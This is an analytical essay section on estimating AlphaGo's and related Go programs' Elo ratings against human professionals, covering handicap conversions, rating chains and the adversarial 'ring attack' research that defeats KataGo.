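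### Sudden or steady progress

AlphaGo's ratings can support the argument that AI progress comes in sudden jumps or the argument that it is steady. The case for a jump starts with computer Go before 2015. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook with a preface dated 2020, describes Go programs as stuck around strong amateur level for years. Experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

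The 2016 ratings allow a rough check on that expectation. GnuGo, rated 431, uses methods older than Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006. Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, was among the best programs of 2015. If GnuGo represents the level of programs in 2006, they gained 1,498 points in nine years, or about 166 a year. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed another nine or ten years to reach Lee Sedol's rating of about 3,518, which is close to what the experts expected. AlphaGo Fan was already 1,215 points above Crazy Stone, or about seven years of progress at the same rate. This is only an order-of-magnitude comparison, since GnuGo ran on one processor and Crazy Stone on 32.

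The argument for steady progress rests on hardware and the long history of AlphaGo's methods. Hardware explains part of AlphaGo's jump in rating, but probably not most of it. With one GPU, AlphaGo rated 2,181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone, or about a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace. But that result is unusually poor. With two GPUs, AlphaGo rated 2,738, which is 809 points above Crazy Stone, or almost five years of progress, even though AlphaGo had 2 seconds per move and Crazy Stone had 5. Hardware explains even less of the later gains, because AlphaGo Master used far fewer chips than AlphaGo Lee.

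Plaat also describes AlphaGo as the product of decades of research, combining tree search from 2006 with deep reinforcement learning, which programs had used to learn Atari video games by 2013. The parts developed gradually, but the ratings jumped when DeepMind combined them and ran them on large machines.

Training curves are poor evidence in this debate because they show how fast a finished method learns on a given amount of hardware, not how long researchers took to develop it. The 20-block AlphaGo Zero's three-day rise looks far more sudden than the trend between versions, but McAllester estimates that those three days contained about eight years of thinking time, spread over many machines.

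*Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post about AlphaZero, judged the achievement in Go partly by AlphaGo Zero's lead of more than 1,500 points over the best humans. That lead comes from the 5,185 rating of the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero's results do not show that it had the same lead.

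## Comparing the ratings with those of human professionals

AlphaGo Master is the only version with a long record against professionals. It won 60 online games in a row between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-rated player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind published no games between AlphaGo Zero and professionals, so Zero's rating of 5,185 cannot be checked directly against human results.

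### What 60 straight wins show

Like any clean sweep, the 60–0 score gives only a lower limit on the rating gap. If AlphaGo Master wins each game with probability p, it wins 60 in a row with probability p^60, which drops below 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/60) = 0.951. In Elo terms that is 400 × log10(0.951/0.049), or about 516 points. So we can say with 95% confidence that AlphaGo Master was at least 516 points stronger than its average opponent. (The intervals given earlier for other matches are two-sided, and on that stricter standard the limit is 479.)

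In *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode) ?*, Vargo (2017) asked the forum Life in 19x19 how strong the opponents were, and another member, pookpooi, passed on a calculation from a Chinese website. It used the goratings.org ratings of the opponents identified in 49 of the games, which ranged from 3,109 to Ke Jie's 3,627 and averaged 3,447. Adding 516 gives 3,963, or 4,016 if the true average was nearer 3,500. Treating the opponents as one average player slightly understates the limit, because the strongest opponents account for most of the risk of a loss.

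The Chinese calculation gave a rating of 4,123. It added one imaginary loss to the 49 wins, which makes a 98% win rate and a gap of 676 points. The result is a rough estimate, although it was presented as a minimum, because a program rated 4,000 would have about a 14% chance of winning all 49 games.

The table shows how little the 60–0 score says about ratings well above 4,000. It assumes opponents at 3,447.

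| AlphaGo Master's true rating | Gap | Chance of winning 60–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 553 | 9% |
| 4,250 | 803 | 56% |
| 4,500 | 1,053 | 87% |
| 4,858 | 1,411 | 98% |

A program rated 4,500 would very probably have produced the same score as one rated 4,858. The online games therefore support a rating of about 4,000 or more, but they don't show whether DeepMind's figure is accurate.

The games were also fast, and most allowed 20 or 30 seconds a move once any main time ran out. Uberdude objected in Vargo's thread that nobody had Elo ratings for Ke Jie or the others at that speed. Mike Novack added that short time limits weaken people, while a program can make up for them with faster hardware. Both points suggest the gap could be smaller at tournament speed.

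The Wuzhen games were slower, but there were only three. A 3–0 score alone does not establish at the 95% level that AlphaGo Master was stronger than Ke Jie, as the lower limit for its rating is 94 points below his. Adding these three wins to the 60 raises the overall lower limit from 516 to 525. AlphaGo's half-point margin in the first game does not show that Ke Jie was close in strength, because the program maximises its chance of winning, whatever the margin.

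### Shin Jin-seo and AlphaGo Lee

Fairbairn (2021), in *5-year retrospective of AI*, relayed a Korean list that included both people and programs. It rated Shin Jin-seo, the top professional, at 3,831, above AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and Ke Jie at 3,728. Fairbairn thought it "indisputable" that one human rating had passed AlphaGo Lee's. Goratings.org lists Shin higher still for later games, at 3,875 in May 2023 and 3,863 in May 2024. Taken at face value, the 124-point lead from May 2024 means that Shin would win about 67% of games against AlphaGo Lee.

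The Korean list is certainly wrong to put AlphaGo Master at 3,665, below AlphaGo Lee. At that rating, its chance of winning 60–0 against opponents averaging 3,447 would have been less than one in three million. David Wu, who developed the open-source Go program KataGo and posts as lightvector, replied that every published result puts AlphaGo Master far above AlphaGo Lee. The same list gave 3,665 to the Chinese professional Gu Zihao, so someone may have copied the wrong line.

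The comparison between Shin and AlphaGo Lee is harder to dismiss, but the two ratings come from different versions of the scale. AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 has stayed fixed since 2017, while goratings.org keeps revising past ratings. A member posting in the thread *Shin Jinseo* (2019), who had checked the site daily, saw Shin first pass 3,700 around 22 July, but the site's history soon dated this to 22 May. If ratings on the site have generally drifted upwards since 2016, the drift has raised Shin's rating but not AlphaGo Lee's.

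Even a small shift in the ratings would affect the comparison. The Korean list gives Lee Sedol a peak of 3,583, compared with his reported 3,518 during the Seoul match. If his rating in Seoul had been 3,583, the 4–1 score would put AlphaGo Lee at 3,583 + 241 = 3,824, only seven points below Shin's 2021 rating. The five games in Seoul are a much larger source of error, because the 95% interval they give for AlphaGo Lee's rating extends more than 450 points either side of Shin's 2021 rating.

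There is still a decent case, independent of the ratings, that Shin is as strong as AlphaGo Lee. Wu found the idea "relatively plausible" because of Leela Zero, which began to beat professionals when its network had about 10 blocks and was dominant by the time it moved to 15. Yet Wu would not confidently bet against today's professionals if they played some of those early networks. Uberdude also reported that, according to DeepMind employees and the AlphaGo documentary, AlphaGo Lee misjudged positions as badly as it did in the fourth Seoul game about once in five games. A professional with time to practise against it might have caused such errors more often.

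Goratings.org probably gave AlphaGo a lower rating in 2016 than DeepMind later did. The Chinese calculation in Vargo's thread, which uses the site's ratings, is based on a rating of 3,600 for the older AlphaGo. If that was the site's figure, AlphaGo Lee was rated below Ke Jie on the human list, and at least four professionals had higher ratings by December 2021. Both 3,600 and 3,739 come from the same match, but the choice between them changes how many people seem to have overtaken the program.

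### Why Elo gaps do not convert to handicap stones

A handicap stone has no fixed value in Elo points. It is worth a certain number of points on the board, but an Elo gap describes how often one player wins, and the effect of a few extra board points on the win rate depends on how consistently both sides play. Uberdude guessed that, with two stones against an equal opponent, a top professional would win at least 95% of the time, a European 4-dan amateur about 75% and a 14-kyu player about 60%. By these guesses, two stones are worth at least 512 Elo points to the professional, about 191 to the 4-dan and about 70 to the 14-kyu.

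Handicaps also have a ceiling that Elo ratings lack. A perfect player would almost never lose, so its rating could be thousands of points above any human's, but nobody thinks it could give a professional dozens of stones. John Fairbairn still tried to convert Elo points to stones in Uberdude's thread on the AlphaZero paper. He assumed that Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were about three stones apart and estimated 200 points per stone, which implied that AlphaGo Zero could give the best humans eight or nine stones. He didn't believe that result, and thought even half that number was a stretch.

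A 2026 match gave some direct evidence. Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won 2–1, Live in the Future reported. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he also had a time advantage, and the organisers meant the two together to make the chances roughly equal. The Korean list had KataGo above 5,000 in 2021, more than 1,100 points ahead of Shin. At Fairbairn's rate, that gap would equal nearly six stones. The three games suggest that six would be far too many, but they can't show that two is right, since the 95% interval for Shin's win rate runs from 9% to 99%.

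DeepMind measured handicaps between its own programs. Andy Okun (2017) reported in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* on a talk that David Silver gave during the Ke Jie match. Silver said that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier software, such as Crazy Stone, that AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The published ratings imply a different number of Elo points per stone for each of these handicaps.

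| Stronger program | Weaker program | Stones | Rating gap | Elo points per stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Crazy Stone | 4 | 1,215 | 304 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 3 | 595 | 198 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 3 | 1,119 | 373 |

Some of the variation may come from errors in the ratings, especially in the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. Silver also warned that these stones do not necessarily translate into handicaps against human players. Professionals at the event suggested that AlphaGo plays slack moves when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up, while a human professional would protect the lead more carefully. AlphaGo Master's three-stone advantage over AlphaGo Lee therefore does not mean that it could have given Lee Sedol three stones.

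Programs can also play badly when giving a handicap. Leela Zero played Lee Ha-jin, a retired Korean professional known online as Haylee, and won easily both in even games and when giving two stones. Uberdude would have expected a human who won like that to win at three stones too, but Leela Zero started to play silly moves and Lee won comfortably. A program trained on even games has seen few positions where it starts so far behind. Its strength can drop sharply with one more stone, which a fixed number of rating points per stone would not predict.

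### Estimates for a copy of AlphaZero

A program that has never played people can be given a human rating only through a chain of other players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) used several chains to rate a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move, and the resulting ratings differed widely. Earlier researchers had measured the replica's Elo lead over Pachi and GnuGo, which both have approximate human ranks from the KGS server.

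Wang and colleagues converted those ranks to the European Go Federation's rating, known as GoR, which uses its own formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − G_A)/(3300 − G_B))^7),

where G_A and G_B are the players' GoR ratings. They then used Ilya Shikshin, a European professional with ratings on both lists (2,830 GoR and 2,979 on goratings.org), to cross from one scale to the other.

Pachi at 10,000 simulations has a 2-dan rank, which corresponds to 2,200 GoR. The replica's lead of 1,868 Elo points over Pachi means odds of about 46,800 to 1, and the seventh root of that is 4.647. Dividing 3,300 − 2,200 = 1,100 by 4.647 gives 236.7, so the replica's GoR is 3,300 − 236.7 = 3,063. Against Shikshin, the formula then gives odds of (470/236.7)^7, or about 122 to 1. Those odds equal a lead of 834 Elo points, and adding that to 2,979 gives 3,813.

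| Anchor | Assumed rank | GoR | Replica's lead in Elo | Replica on goratings.org |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2 dan | 2,200 | 1,868 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | At most 4 dan | 2,400 | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| GnuGo, level 10 | 10–11 kyu | 1,050 | 2,099 | 3,174 |

The top human was rated 3,845 at the time, so the same program would be either just below the best player in the world or ranked about 300th. Wang and colleagues warn that gaps this large are unreliable.

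The estimates differ by up to 639 points, entirely because of how the weak anchors compare with people. None of the difference comes from the replica's own games. In games between programs, Pachi at 10,000 simulations was 231 Elo points stronger than GnuGo, but the GoR formula puts them 870 points apart by their assumed human ranks, which is 639 points more. Similarly, the tenfold increase in search gained Pachi 638 points against programs but at most 244 by human rank, which accounts for the 394 points between the two Pachi estimates.

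The GnuGo estimate also depends on the rank assigned to GnuGo. DeepMind's 2016 paper lists it at 5 kyu on KGS, not 10 or 11. At 100 GoR points per rank, 5 kyu corresponds to 1,600, which raises the replica's rating from 3,174 to about 3,515.

Wang and colleagues added a fourth chain, which runs from a faster-searching AlphaZero through the 20-block AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee to Lee Sedol. It puts the replica 31 points above Lee Sedol, or at about 3,549 if his rating was 3,518. This chain depends on a rating of about 4,500 for the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, read off DeepMind's chart. The forum readings discussed earlier, 4,350 and 4,884, would change the result to 3,399 and 3,933. The chain also depends on the assumption that a match with two hours per player is evidence of the strength of a program thinking for one second.

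### When a weak player beats a superhuman program

All of these chains assume transitivity. The main experiment by Wang and colleagues is a counterexample to the view, which some researchers had argued for, that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. They trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It trained by playing KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

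The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The team estimates KataGo's goratings.org rating at about 4,500 when it searches only 512 positions per move. That estimate also relies on transitivity and on an assumption about how an older program would do against the best human, but there is little doubt that KataGo is superhuman at these settings. Searching 10 million positions per move reduced KataGo's losses, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

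The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe and then loses. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until a move before the capture. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. The unmodified adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained on.

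Attempts to fix the weakness have partly succeeded. An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass too soon. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about passing, and further training then produced the ring attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network searching 32 positions per move. After more training, however, a revised adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. Wu said in a March 2026 interview that he still had no systematic solution, although the added examples usually let KataGo's search find the right answer.

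A single Elo rating cannot describe the adversary's strength. Its results against KataGo imply a lead of 623 points and a rating above 5,100, close to AlphaGo Zero's, but its losses to amateurs imply a rating more than 3,000 points lower, since even a 6-dan program on KGS rated only 1,929 on DeepMind's scale. A rating fitted to both sets of games would fall somewhere in between and would not predict the results of either set.

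KataGo's rating remains more reliable. The program wins about as often as before against opponents who play ordinary Go, so the rating still predicts those games. But it doesn't guarantee that KataGo will beat every lower-rated player, particularly one who has studied the program for weaknesses. Two programs with the same rating may differ greatly in how easily an opponent can exploit them.

Nobody has been able to run this kind of test on AlphaGo, because DeepMind never released it. The professionals who lost to AlphaGo Master online had at most a handful of games each to look for a flaw. Wu thinks AlphaGo Zero almost certainly had no special protection against some traps that players discovered later, including a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. He suggested that even a human might sometimes beat it, given enough attempts.
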